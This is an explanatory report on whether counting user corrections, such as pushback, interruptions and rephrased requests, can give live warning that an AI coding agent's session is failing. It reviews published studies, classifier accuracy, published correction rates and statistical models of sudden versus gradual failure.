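# User corrections as a live signal that an AI agent's session is failing

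## What is a user correction, and why monitor it?

A user correction is any message or action by which a person signals that an AI system's work is wrong and tries to change it. Corrections matter most with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that take actions such as editing files or running commands, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. Researchers and companies now study large logs of agent sessions and can see where people objected. If objections accumulate after an agent gets stuck, counting them during a session might give early warning that it is failing. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents in 2025 and 2026 and may not apply to other assistants.

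### A session that goes wrong

In an invented example, a woman who runs a small web shop opens a session with an agent. A session is one continuous piece of work, from the first request to the last message. She asks the agent to correct a misspelt heading, then to add a delivery date to the page that lists her orders. The agent does both correctly. Each of these exchanges is a turn, meaning one user message and everything the agent does in reply.

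In turn 3 she asks for pagination. The agent builds a list that loads more orders as she scrolls, and reports success. In turn 4 she explains that she meant numbered pages, and the agent adds page numbers beside the list but leaves the scrolling in. She tells it to remove the scrolling. It does so in turn 5, but the page now tries to load all 4,000 orders at once. She reports that the page freezes, and the agent fixes this by restoring the endless scrolling. In turn 7 she spells out the request again, then stops the agent when it starts to install a scrolling library. She tells it to undo everything since turn 2, which it does correctly in turn 8. When she asks again for numbered pages, the agent adds a "load more" button. She objects, gets endless scrolling again in turn 10, and closes the window without sending another message.

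*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies 16,118 episodes of misalignment in 20,574 coding sessions. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left something unspecified. One agent, for example, took pagination to mean infinite scroll.

Her written objections after a finished turn are pushback, and her stopping the agent in turn 7 is an interruption. Both are user corrections. She corrected the agent in six of the ten turns (turns 3 to 7, and turn 9), so the session's correction rate is 60%. Turn 7 counts once, although she both stopped the agent and then rejected its work. From turn 3 onward the session is in a failure regime, a lasting state in which each turn is much less likely to go well until something changes. The successful undo in turn 8 does not end the regime, because good turns can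 still happen during one, but less often. If the agent had built numbered pages in turn 4, the session would have had one error, one correction and no regime.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, contains sessions much like this. In one, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. A language model that rated the sessions for success gave that session 10 out of 100. In another, a user asked for an edit to a README file, interrupted the agent when it started running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word.

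Not every follow-up message is a correction. The labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, exclude from pushback any message that gives the next step after finished work, answers the agent's question or adds information the agent could not have had. They do include a question that doubts one of the agent's choices. Labellers cannot identify pushback from tone alone. They have to look at what the agent had just done, and sometimes at earlier turns. "Numbered pages, please" is a complaint if the user has already asked twice, and Tang and colleagues point out that pushback in turn 8 may make sense only against an instruction in turn 3.

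### The hypothesis and its four conditions

It makes sense to watch a session live, instead of reviewing it the next day, because an agent's mistakes have immediate effects. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, argues that early detection can prevent one failure from setting off others, and that the need for it grows when actions are hard to reverse. The shop owner lost some time, but an agent that deletes records or sends payments can do more harm in eight turns.

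The hypothesis is that a failure regime raises the chance that a turn draws a correction, so that a run of corrections is evidence of the regime. Call the chance of a correction *p* when the agent is working normally and *q* in a failure regime. By Bayes' rule, each corrected turn multiplies the odds that the session is in a regime by *q*/*p*, and each uncorrected turn multiplies them by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). (This treats turns as independent once the state of the session is given, which is a simplification.)

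Suppose that one session in ten is in a regime, and that users correct 60% of turns in those sessions (*q*) and 20% in the others (*p*). Each correction then triples the odds that a session is in a regime, and each uncorrected turn halves them. Three corrections in a row raise the probability from 10% to 75%. If *p* were 45% instead, the same three corrections would raise it only to about 21%. So a high correction rate in bad sessions is of little use unless the rate in good sessions is much lower.

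*p* and *q* are far apart only if users notice failures, point them out soon enough, and rarely object when the agent is working well.

Users do not always make the effort to notice mistakes. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants. One looked only at the overall structure of a reply and called this "more of a gut check". Another, when short of time, copied and pasted the output without thinking about feedback. A made-up reference in a list of five papers is easier to miss than a frozen web page.

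People who notice a problem may not report it. Some of those interviewed found it hard to explain what was wrong, and many restarted the conversation or did the work by hand. Inexperienced users often gave up because they didn't know they could give feedback. Sharma and colleagues also cite a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained any feedback. Coding logs miss some corrections too. When a developer rewrites the agent's code without comment, the chat contains no objection, so Tang and colleagues excluded such cases from their study.

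Some participants stopped giving feedback once the assistant had got basic things wrong more than twice, and one would drop a task that wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes. An alarm that waits for a fourth correction will miss users like these. Long turns also delay corrections. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent Claude Code and its other agent traffic, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If the agent goes wrong in the first minute of such a turn and nobody is watching, the user won't object until about 45 minutes later.

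The requirement that users stay quiet when things go well seems the least likely of the four to hold, at least for coding. Users in *SWE-chat* push back after roughly 46% of prompts, yet 87.5% of sessions get a success rating of 50 or more out of 100. Unless the badly rated sessions are far longer than the others, much of that pushback comes from work that ends acceptably. The ratings probably overstate the agents' success, since a user who throws away all of the agent's output may leave no session in the data, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was what they call an expert nitpicker, who keeps to a stable goal and, as a normal part of working, corrects the details of how the agent gets there.

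Interruptions also have mixed causes. Anthropic had its model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% they stopped an agent that was slow, hanging or doing too much. But in 7% users had received enough help to carry on alone, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Outside coding, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations with Claude, found some friction or misunderstanding in 49.7% of them. It separately classifies whether the friction was productive, because a user and an assistant can work through a difficulty and make progress.

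### Scoring an alarm

Imagine an alarm that watches 100 sessions, of which 20 are truly failing. The numbers are invented.

| | Alarm sounds | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly failing | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Working normally | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which machine learning papers usually call recall, is the share of failing sessions that the alarm flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are failing, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The other ten flagged sessions are false alarms.

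Precision depends heavily on how common failure is. If only 5 of the 100 sessions were failing, and the alarm caught the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of the healthy ones, its precision would drop from 60% to about 24%, so about three in four flags would be mistaken. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm users and operators or miss critical failures, and a single alarm can cause both problems.

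An alarm can also be correct but come too late, which the table does not show. Detection delay is the number of turns between the start of a failure regime and the alarm. In the web-shop session, a rule that waits for three corrected turns in a row would have triggered the alarm when the user reported the frozen page, three turns after the trouble began. A rule that triggers at the first correction would have done so two turns earlier, but it would also trigger in every healthy session where someone asks for a small change.

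### Rephrasing in search and voice assistants

The idea of inferring dissatisfaction from what people do next is older than AI agents. In *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006) studied 152 telephone dialogues with a train-timetable system, when other researchers were already trying to predict which calls would go badly. The paper defines a correction as a turn in which the user tries to fix an earlier error by the system. The system misunderstood 43% of first attempts at a correction, 57% of second attempts and 63% of third attempts. The rates for later attempts fluctuate and are based on few cases. One likely reason for the misunderstandings was that callers spoke louder and longer when correcting, which speech recognisers handled poorly. Typed corrections avoid that problem, but the shop owner's attempt to fix an error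 also led to another failure.

The clearest early numbers come from web search. In *Beyond Clicks*, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) proposed that a similar query within about five minutes implies dissatisfaction with the first one. On roughly 6,000 query pairs labelled by human judges, a fuller model of rephrasing, which used no click data, identified dissatisfied queries with 97.6% precision and 68.4% sensitivity. Precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, where positive cases are much rarer than in the sample, which had equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The model missed some of the dissatisfied queries because people gave up without trying again. In a second set of 7,628 search tasks, rated by the searchers themselves, success fell from 90% of tasks with one query to 71% of tasks with five, so most people still found what they wanted after four rewordings.

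Voice assistants adopted the same signal. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), a paper on Amazon's Alexa, lists rephrasing as a sign of dissatisfaction, along with cutting the assistant off, abandoning the conversation, and opening the next request with "no" or "I said". It describes these signals as easy to collect at scale but noisy. In *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents*, another Alexa team, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2021), used people's rewordings to repair requests such as "play maj and dragons", a mishearing of the band Imagine Dragons. Their model counted a session as a success whenever it found no sign of failure, so it treated users as satisfied if they silently put up with the wrong song.

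*TRACE* (2026), a system that looks for the causes of agent failures, still treats rewording and repetition as implicit signs of dissatisfaction, alongside explicit signs such as a thumbs-down. It gives implicit signs less weight and escalates a session based on the strongest single sign. It therefore never combines several weak signs, but the hypothesis about failure regimes depends on combining them.

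### One session or a whole service

Corrections can serve two purposes, and evidence that they work for one does not show that they work for the other. One is to flag a single live session so that the system or a person can intervene before the user gives up. Litman and colleagues suggested that a dialogue system that detects corrections could change its strategy or pass the caller to a human operator. A coding agent could stop and ask what "pagination" means. Flagging a live session is difficult because the evidence is perhaps ten turns from one user, who may be fussy or may never complain.

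The other purpose is to track a whole service over days or weeks, to see whether a new model or a software update has made things worse. The correction rate is more precise here because it is measured over many more turns. If the true rate is 45% and turns are independent, chance alone moves the observed rate by about 16 percentage points either way in a sample of ten turns, but by only about half a point in a sample of 10,000. Ponnusamy and colleagues pooled data from millions of Alexa customers, checked every four hours whether rewritten requests met more friction than the originals, and dropped the rewrites that did. At Anthropic, human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests that the agent improved rather than that users became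 less attentive.

A service-wide correction rate cannot identify which session is failing now. It can also change because the mix of users changes, even if the agent stays the same. The number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and if new users correct the agent more or less often than existing users, that growth shifts the rate.

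## How are corrections counted, and how common are they?

Calculating a correction rate requires a rule for deciding which messages in a log are corrections. Interruptions are easy to count because the log contains a marker wherever a user stopped the agent. Written pushback is harder to find. Some companies match keywords, while researchers usually ask a language model to label each message or to read a whole session and list what went wrong. Depending on the method, figures for coding agents range from about one correction in twenty turns to one in two.

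### Keyword matching

The simplest method searches each message for words that annoyed people use. Developers learned on March 31, 2026 that Claude Code does this, when Anthropic accidentally published the program's source code. *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026) listed "frustration regexes" (patterns for matching text) among the discoveries the same day.

docs.rs' *ai-agent 0.88.0*, the code of a toolkit inspired by the leak, shows how such a scan works. The program converts a message to lower case and looks for any of about thirty words and phrases, such as "wtf", "horrible", "so frustrating" and "this sucks". If it finds one, it marks the message as negative. It ignores everything else, including what the agent had just done. According to a developer quoted in Futurism's *Rage Counter*, a match in Claude Code adds a label to Anthropic's usage data and doesn't change the agent's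 behaviour. Kim told the reporter of Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* that matching costs nothing, whereas running a language model on every message would be expensive. Kim sees the result as a "product health metric", which shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases.

A list like this misses polite complaints. If the web shop's owner writes "the page freezes when I open it", nothing on the list matches. It also flags messages that aren't about the agent, such as a request to replace "that horrible old logo".

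Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, measured how much a similar list misses. Three in-house experts labelled 555 real conversations with their company's automated assistant, which books appointments and directs people to the right department. About a third of the conversations involved a frustrated user. The company's keyword list, mostly swear words, insults and expressions of anger, had a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 1%. The perfect precision means little because the list caught only one or two of roughly 180 frustrated users. Users said only about three words at a time, and they often showed frustration by repeating themselves. The experts also found frustration hard to judge, reaching a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

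Keywords did no better with a coding agent. In *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI*, Amyot (2026) analysed the logs of a ten-week project in which Claude Code wrote almost all of a software tool. A keyword classifier failed to detect corrections at all. Amyot attributes this to the fact that correcting an agent depends on what a message means, not on which words it contains.

Keyword rules can also apply a label too often, which can change a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares ways of labelling why programmers later changed a piece of code. The keyword rules labelled a change as a bug fix whenever its description contained a sign of one. Their agreement with a human annotator stayed below a kappa of 0.4, while the best single language model reached 0.71. With the keyword labels, programmers seemed to change code written by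 two agents, Copilot and Codex, for different reasons than they changed human-written code, but this difference disappeared when language models did the labelling.

A keyword count can still help track frustration across a whole service. If a small but constant share of frustrated users swear, a doubling of matches between two releases suggests that about twice as many users are frustrated. For a single live session, the count is almost useless because most users in trouble never trigger a match.

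### Labelling each message in context

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues had a language model read a message and the conversation before it, then assign the message one of four labels. A "correction", which is only one kind of user correction, supplies missing information or a new direction, as in "I said X not Y". A "rejection" refuses or reverts the work without saying how to fix it ("undo that"). A "failure report" states that something doesn't work ("it's still crashing"). Everything else is "non-pushback". The shop owner's explanation that she meant numbered pages is a correction, and her message about the frozen page is a failure report.

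Two of the instructions can inflate the count. The model has to treat a change of plan, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction, although the agent may have done nothing wrong. In unclear cases, it should lean towards pushback when a message contains words like "wrong", "broken" or "undo". A request to repair a login page that was broken before the session began could therefore count as pushback.

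People can make this judgement reliably. Two of the researchers independently labelled 90 messages and agreed on whether a message was pushback in 94.4% of cases (a kappa of 0.888) and on the exact label in 88.9%. The model they used, Qwen3.5-9B, did worse. On 100 messages for which the researchers had settled the right answer, it correctly separated pushback from other messages in 79% of cases and chose the right one of the four labels in 67%. With only 100 test messages, its true accuracy on the first task could be anywhere from about 70% to 86%. GPT-5.4 scored 83% and 74%, but the researchers chose the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B because sending the whole preceding transcript with every message is expensive.

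If one label in five is wrong, a ten-turn session contains two wrong labels on average. That is enough to create a false run of three corrections or break up a real one. But the method suits live use because the model needs only what came before the message.

Earlier messages help a lot when frustration shows as repetition. In tests by Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, GPT-4o found 96% of the frustrated users with 74% precision when it read the full conversation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is averaged over frustrated and other users, was 0.86 with the full conversation and 0.67 with only the last message. It typically erred in long negotiations over a time slot, where a user who says "no" several times may be calm.

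Some classifiers of this kind perform poorly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, check every user message in 109 chatbot conversations for feedback. It found 36% of the feedback, and its precision was 61%, which is close to what random guessing would have reached because most of the messages contained feedback. Human annotators agreed with each other on the same question with a kappa of 0.70.

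### Extracting episodes from whole sessions

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each of their 20,574 coding sessions from start to finish and list the episodes in which developer and agent were misaligned. Their software first shortened long agent turns but kept every user message in full. For each episode, the model wrote a record with a description, quotations with turn numbers, and a confidence level. It was instructed to record an episode only if the developer had visibly objected and the problem had significantly hindered progress, and to miss an episode rather than invent one. The researchers then dropped low-confidence records, which left 29,896.

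In a second pass, the same model received only the record and checked whether the quotations supported the description. It kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%.

In 42% of the rejected records, the model had applied its own standard of good behaviour, for example by faulting an agent for unrequested work that the developer had never complained about. The other 58% relied on something outside the log. Most often, the model had marked a task as never carried out, although many tools record commands and file edits outside the chat.

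Two experts reviewed 200 of the surviving records, disagreed on six, and concluded that 93% described genuine episodes (with a margin of error from 89% to 96%). Annotators also rated how completely the model had covered 30 sessions, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. This is a rating, so it doesn't mean that the method found 88% of all episodes. When the researchers removed the definitions of typical errors from the instructions for the second pass, the model kept 74% of records in a test instead of 56%, and 27 of 30 newly kept records were false positives.

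Whole-session extraction is less suited to a live alarm because the model can use later turns to interpret earlier ones. Tang and colleagues suggest running their pipeline continuously on live sessions, but they measured its precision on finished logs. In 13% of the rejected records, the model had counted an incomplete task as the agent's failure when the session had ended before the agent could finish. The current task in a live session is always incomplete, so this error could be more common there.

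### Detecting dissatisfaction itself

Some researchers measure the tone of users' messages to find the feeling behind a correction. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied about 36,000 turns by 372 Google developers using an internal coding assistant. A language model rated the tone of every message after the first in a conversation. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, while developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6%. The model often mistook pasted error logs for negative messages, so the researchers added a step that separates the developer's own words from the log and rates them again. The final ratings matched human labels in 75% of sampled messages, and in 85% for the negative class. Agreement between the two human raters had a kappa of 0.72.

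Many corrections, such as "I meant numbered pages", have a neutral tone, which may be one reason negative messages are much rarer than pushback.

Recognising dissatisfaction that users themselves report is a harder test for a model. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, November 2026) used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. The models had to pick out the user messages that came directly after such a response, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

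The researchers scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), where recall is another word for sensitivity. A model rates how likely each message is to follow a dissatisfying response. The researchers calculate precision and sensitivity for the messages rated above a high threshold, then repeat this as they lower the threshold step by step. The results form a curve of precision against sensitivity, and the area under it is the average precision over all levels of sensitivity. A perfect model scores 100%. A model that guesses at random has an expected score of 17.8%, the share of positive messages in the data, because its precision is about equal to that share at every threshold.

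The best result was 33.2%, about 15 points above that baseline. This means that, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, about one in three flagged messages followed a response that the user disliked. This is too weak to justify acting on a single message. The same model scored 32.0% when given only the assistant's response, so the user's words added just 1.2 points.

GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it saw only the user's message and 19.9% when it also saw the response before it. It sometimes mistook an ordinary change of topic for dissatisfaction. The finding that context helps came from a different kind of test, in which Hernandez Caralt and colleagues had outsiders label whole conversations, where repetition is easy to see. Saito and colleagues used the user's private verdict on one response, which may not show in the next message. Adding the user's own previous message did help some methods.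 One that searches for unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8%. It could then notice changes in how someone wrote, as when a user followed a longer request with the single word "SHORTER".

### Published rates and why they differ

In the September 2026 version of *SWE-chat*, users of Claude Code pushed back on 45.7% of turns and interrupted another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September. The pushback rate was about the same whether the agent had written nearly all of the code or only some of it. It varied more by type of task, and was 74% for prompts about the visual design of web pages and apps. Tang and colleagues cite the first version of the dataset, released in April with less than a third as many sessions, in which users pushed back on 41% of turns and interrupted 5%. Both versions cover only developers who chose to publish their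 logs, and about 16% of the sessions in the newer one come from the company that makes the logging tool.

Tang and colleagues found 0.051 episodes per turn in command-line sessions, where developers type requests into a terminal, and 0.132 in code editor sessions. Most of the command-line sessions come from the first version of *SWE-chat*, yet the command-line rate is only about a ninth of the pushback rate in the newer version.

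| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Pushback, including changes of plan | 45.7% of turns |
| Baumann and colleagues | Pushback or interruption | 50.2% of turns |
| Amyot | Correcting an agent's mistake | 18.0% of messages |
| Nam and colleagues | Negative tone | About 7% of turns |
| Tang and colleagues, editor | Distinct episodes with evidence | 0.132 per turn |
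| Tang and colleagues, command line | Distinct episodes with evidence | 0.051 per turn |

Part of the gap comes from the unit being counted. Tang and colleagues count episodes, which can each include several corrections. They count a new episode only when the developer objects to a different defect, cites a different broken instruction or asks for a different remedy. The shop owner corrected the agent in six of ten turns, but her session might contain only two or three episodes, such as the misread request for pagination and the frozen page. Her rate would then fall from 60% to 20% or 30%.

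Some definitions are also stricter than others. *SWE-chat* counts a change of plan as pushback even if the agent made no mistake, while Tang and colleagues require a problem that held the developer up. Amyot counted individual messages, as *SWE-chat* does, but only those that corrected an agent's mistake, and found a rate of 18%. At least 50 of the 107 requests for a fix in that project didn't meet that definition. The project had only one developer, so the low rate may also reflect that person's habits or the kind of work.

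The evidence check explains only a small part of the difference. It kept 53.4% of the command-line records, so without it the rate would have been about 0.095 per turn, still only a fifth of the *SWE-chat* figure. Most of the remaining difference must come from what each team set out to count, with smaller contributions from the agents and months covered.

The difference between editors and terminals holds when both are measured by the same method, but its cause is uncertain. Developers who use an agent in an editor tend to work in small steps, while command-line users hand over larger tasks. Code that didn't work properly appeared in 23% of editor episodes and 8% of command-line episodes. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so the editor itself may not explain the difference.

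One compromise between loose and strict definitions is to weight the corrections. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that turns *SWE-chat* sessions into tasks with simulated users, gives each explicit correction a weight of 1 and each "nudge", which expresses doubt without naming a defect, a weight of 0.2. A session with three corrections and five nudges therefore scores 4. *TRACE*, by contrast, counts signs that involve no objection at all, such as a failed tool call.

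An alarm that uses a loose definition of corrections would have plenty of data in a short session, but some of it would reflect changes of plan instead of mistakes. Under a strict definition, corrections may be too rare to form a pattern. At 0.051 episodes per turn, a command-line session of the median length, five turns, would contain about a quarter of an episode on average.

### Later turns and longer sessions

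Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Liu and colleagues labelled it by hand in conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages (58%), 26 of 32 third messages (81%), and 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward (96%). In WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations, the share was already 88% at the second message and reached 99% from the fifth onward. Very little of this feedback was positive. At least the LMSYS percentages are too high to serve as base rates, because earlier researchers had already found feedback in those conversations. Both datasets also cover chatbots rather than agents.

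The trend could arise because conversations get worse over time or because the ones going well end sooner. Of the 74 LMSYS conversations with a second message, only 32 had a third and 17 had a fourth. People who get what they want tend to stop, so those who remain are more likely to have a difficult task or a struggling assistant.

This effect can be large. Suppose that 80 easy sessions last three turns each and 20 hard ones last ten. Throughout, users correct 10% of turns in easy sessions and 60% in hard ones. In each of the first three turns, users make corrections in 8 easy sessions and 12 hard ones, so the overall correction rate is 20%. From turn 4 on, only the hard sessions remain, so the rate jumps to 60% even though no session has gotten worse.

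Long conversations are a minority in coding too. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of 66,371 coding conversations from LMSYS and WildChat had only one turn. In a sample of the longer ones, satisfaction fell as the conversation continued and users spent more of their effort correcting errors. At Google, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns and neutral ones about 4. Part of that difference arises because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to write something negative. To find out whether sessions deteriorate, researchers have to compare early and late turns of the same sessions.

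### Correcting a rate for classifier errors

If researchers know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true correction rate from the observed one. Call the observed rate *a* and the true rate *r*. The classifier's sensitivity *s* is here the share of corrected turns that it labels as corrected, and its false positive rate *f* is the share of other turns that it labels as corrected by mistake. The observed rate is made up of correct and mistaken labels:

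*a* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*)

Solving for the true rate gives:

*r* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a classifier labels 46% of turns as corrected, with a sensitivity of 79% and a false positive rate of 21%. The true rate is then (0.46 − 0.21) / (0.79 − 0.21), or about 43%. The missed corrections and false positives nearly cancel out because corrected and uncorrected turns are almost equally common.

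An accuracy of 79% isn't enough to work out the true rate of corrections from the observed rate. In a test set with equal numbers of corrected and other turns, a classifier with *s* = 90% and *f* = 32% has that accuracy, and so does one with *s* = 68% and *f* = 10%. An observed rate of 46% would mean a true rate of 24% with the first classifier and 62% with the second. For *SWE-chat*, however, the agreement figures of the two annotators imply that they marked roughly half of their 90 test messages as pushback. If those messages are typical, the true rate by that definition is probably not far from 46%.

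The formula works only if *s* and *f* were measured on sessions similar to the ones being studied. A classifier tested on coding logs may make different mistakes with a travel-booking assistant. Small test sets also make the corrected rate less precise. A false positive rate of 21% estimated from 50 messages has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which makes the corrected rate uncertain by roughly as much.

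The formula corrects an average but can't identify which labels are wrong, so a live alarm has weaker evidence. In the earlier example, users correct 60% of turns in failing sessions and 20% in others, and three corrections in a row raise the probability of failure from 10% to 75% if the labels are perfect. A classifier with *s* = 79% and *f* = 21% would label about 56% of turns as corrected in failing sessions and 33% in the others. If its errors are independent, three labeled corrections in a row raise the probability to only about 36%.

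## Do sessions fail suddenly or gradually?

A run of corrections is worth acting on only if sessions that go wrong tend to stay wrong. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give fairly good evidence that they do, and that the same model can do well on one attempt at a task and badly on the next. The evidence that quality drops in a single step is weaker, and most of it comes from runs without a real user.

### Two pictures of failure

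In the two-state picture, a session is either normal or failing, and the change happens between one turn and the next. The web-shop agent did well until it took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling, and then it kept returning to that idea. Faults in the surrounding software can also cause the change. For example, a bug in Claude Code degraded sessions after they had been idle for an hour.

If a session fails gradually, each turn is slightly worse than the one before, perhaps because early instructions influence the model less as the conversation grows longer.

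Suppose that 90% of turns go well in a normal state and 20% in a failure state. Before each turn, a normal session has a 5% chance of switching to the failure state, and it never switches back. In a gradual version, every session declines along the same smooth curve, which matches the sudden version's average quality at each turn. Over 20 turns, both versions average about 12.5 good turns per session, but the good turns are distributed very differently across sessions.

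| Good turns out of 20 | Two states | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 18% of sessions | Under 1% |
| 7 to 17 | 56% | About 99% |
| 18 to 20 | 26% | Under 1% |

The spacing of corrections differs too. If users correct 20% of turns in the normal state and 60% after a sudden switch to a failing one, as in the earlier example, the average gap between corrections drops from about five turns to less than two. If the session fails gradually, the gap shrinks little by little.

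If a session is always in one of two states, one correction also helps predict the next. A user who corrects turn 10 has a 47% chance of correcting turn 11, compared with 32% for a user who doesn't. If all sessions declined along the same curve, both users would have a 37% chance.

It's also possible that nothing changes during a session. Some tasks may be too hard for the agent from the first turn, and users would then correct it often. One correction would still predict the next, because it would suggest that the task is hard. Clusters of corrections are therefore not enough to show that a session has switched from going well to failing.

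### Why averages mislead

Call the chance of switching before each turn *h*. The chance that a session is still normal at turn *t* is (1 − *h*)^*t*, so the average share of good turns is:

0.9 × (1 − *h*)^*t* + 0.2 × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*] = 0.2 + 0.7 × (1 − *h*)^*t*

With *h* = 0.05, the average chance of a good turn across sessions falls smoothly from 90% at the start to about 62% at turn 10 and 45% at turn 20. Each individual session is at either 90% or 20%, and every session that gets worse does so in one step. The average falls smoothly because the sessions switch at different times.

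If sessions can also recover, with a chance *r* of returning to normal before each turn, the average levels off. In the long run, a share *r*/(*h* + *r*) of sessions is normal. With *h* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.15, that share is 75%, and the average settles at about 0.73 while individual sessions keep switching back and forth.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) reports a plateau of this kind. It measures how far a model's predictions for the next words differed at each turn from those of GPT-4.1, which was also given the user's goal. The difference stayed within a fairly narrow band as conversations continued, and reminders of the goal reduced it for most models. Because a large difference at one turn tended to shrink at the next, the paper infers a force that pulls a drifting model back. But random variation around a fixed level would produce the same pattern, since a lower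 value is likely to follow an unusually high one. The models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2) were small or old even then, and in the more realistic test they played the customer, not the agent.

*Agent Drift* (2026) describes a decline that speeds up. Its stability index falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points later. These numbers come from a simulation, so they reflect its assumptions and are not evidence about real sessions.

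### Tests on individual sessions

To tell sudden failure from gradual failure, researchers have to look at the order of good and bad turns within each session. A change-point test fits one model with a constant correction rate and another in which the rate changes abruptly once, then compares how probable the observed sequence is under each.

Ten turns are too few to tell whether the correction rate in the web-shop session changed suddenly, gradually, or not at all. The user corrected turns 3 to 7 and turn 9. A model in which the rate jumps from 0% to 75% after turn 2 makes this sequence about nine times as probable as a constant rate of 60% does. A steady rise or fall fits hardly better than the constant rate. But the jump model has two extra parameters, the second rate and the time of the jump. The Akaike criterion, a standard way to penalize extra parameters, divides the model's advantage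 by about seven, leaving it nearly tied with the constant rate.

Researchers therefore need to combine many sessions. If they line the sessions up at the turn where each seemed to get worse and then average them, the result will show a sudden drop even in random data, because they have picked turns that follow good ones and precede bad ones.

A hidden Markov model assumes that each session is in one of several unobserved states, each with its own chance of a good turn, and estimates how often sessions move between them. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applies such a model to benchmark questions that Claude and OpenAI models answered in sequence within a continuous session. It chooses the number of states by testing how well each version predicts outcomes not used to fit it. The results suggest that treating the answers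 as independent can make a reliability estimate look more certain than it is.

Applied to user sessions, the same comparison would support the two-state picture if two states predicted unseen turns better than one state, a smooth trend or a series of many small declines. But the estimated states have no built-in meaning. If sessions almost never switch between them, the states probably describe easy and hard tasks.

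Other tests use a single score per session. Fitting a mixture model can show whether two overlapping groups describe the scores better than one. The dip test checks whether the scores have more than one peak by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and the closest single-peaked one. Both methods can miss a real switch. Two equally large bell-shaped groups with the same spread merge into one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, and sessions that switch halfway through have intermediate scores that fill the gap between the groups. Two peaks wouldn't prove that sessions switch, because a mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce them.

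### The same task, many times

Repeating a task holds its difficulty constant, so if one model's results vary widely, something must have gone differently during the attempts.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. The models received the full task at once in some conversations and piece by piece in others. Performance was 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces.

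The study splits this loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th-percentile score across repeated attempts, which represents a model's good runs. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. *SeDT* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, puts the changes at a 16% fall in aptitude and a 112% rise in unreliability. Bad runs therefore worsened much more than good ones, whereas a small decline in every conversation would have lowered both by similar amounts.

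Laban and Hayashi conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which summarises the study, the models answered before they had enough information and then relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts. The web-shop agent made much the same mistake. But a score for a whole conversation doesn't show when the bad runs went wrong, or whether they did so in one step. Developers have also since replaced those models.

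*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found both patterns. When models answered from memory, receiving a question in pieces lowered scores on their good and bad runs alike. When they could look up documents, scores fell less on good runs and sharply on bad ones, possibly because a poor early search misdirects everything after it. However, in one setting with document search, aptitude also fell for eight of the ten models, while unreliability rose for all ten. Whether failure looks sudden may therefore depend on the model's tools as well as the model itself.

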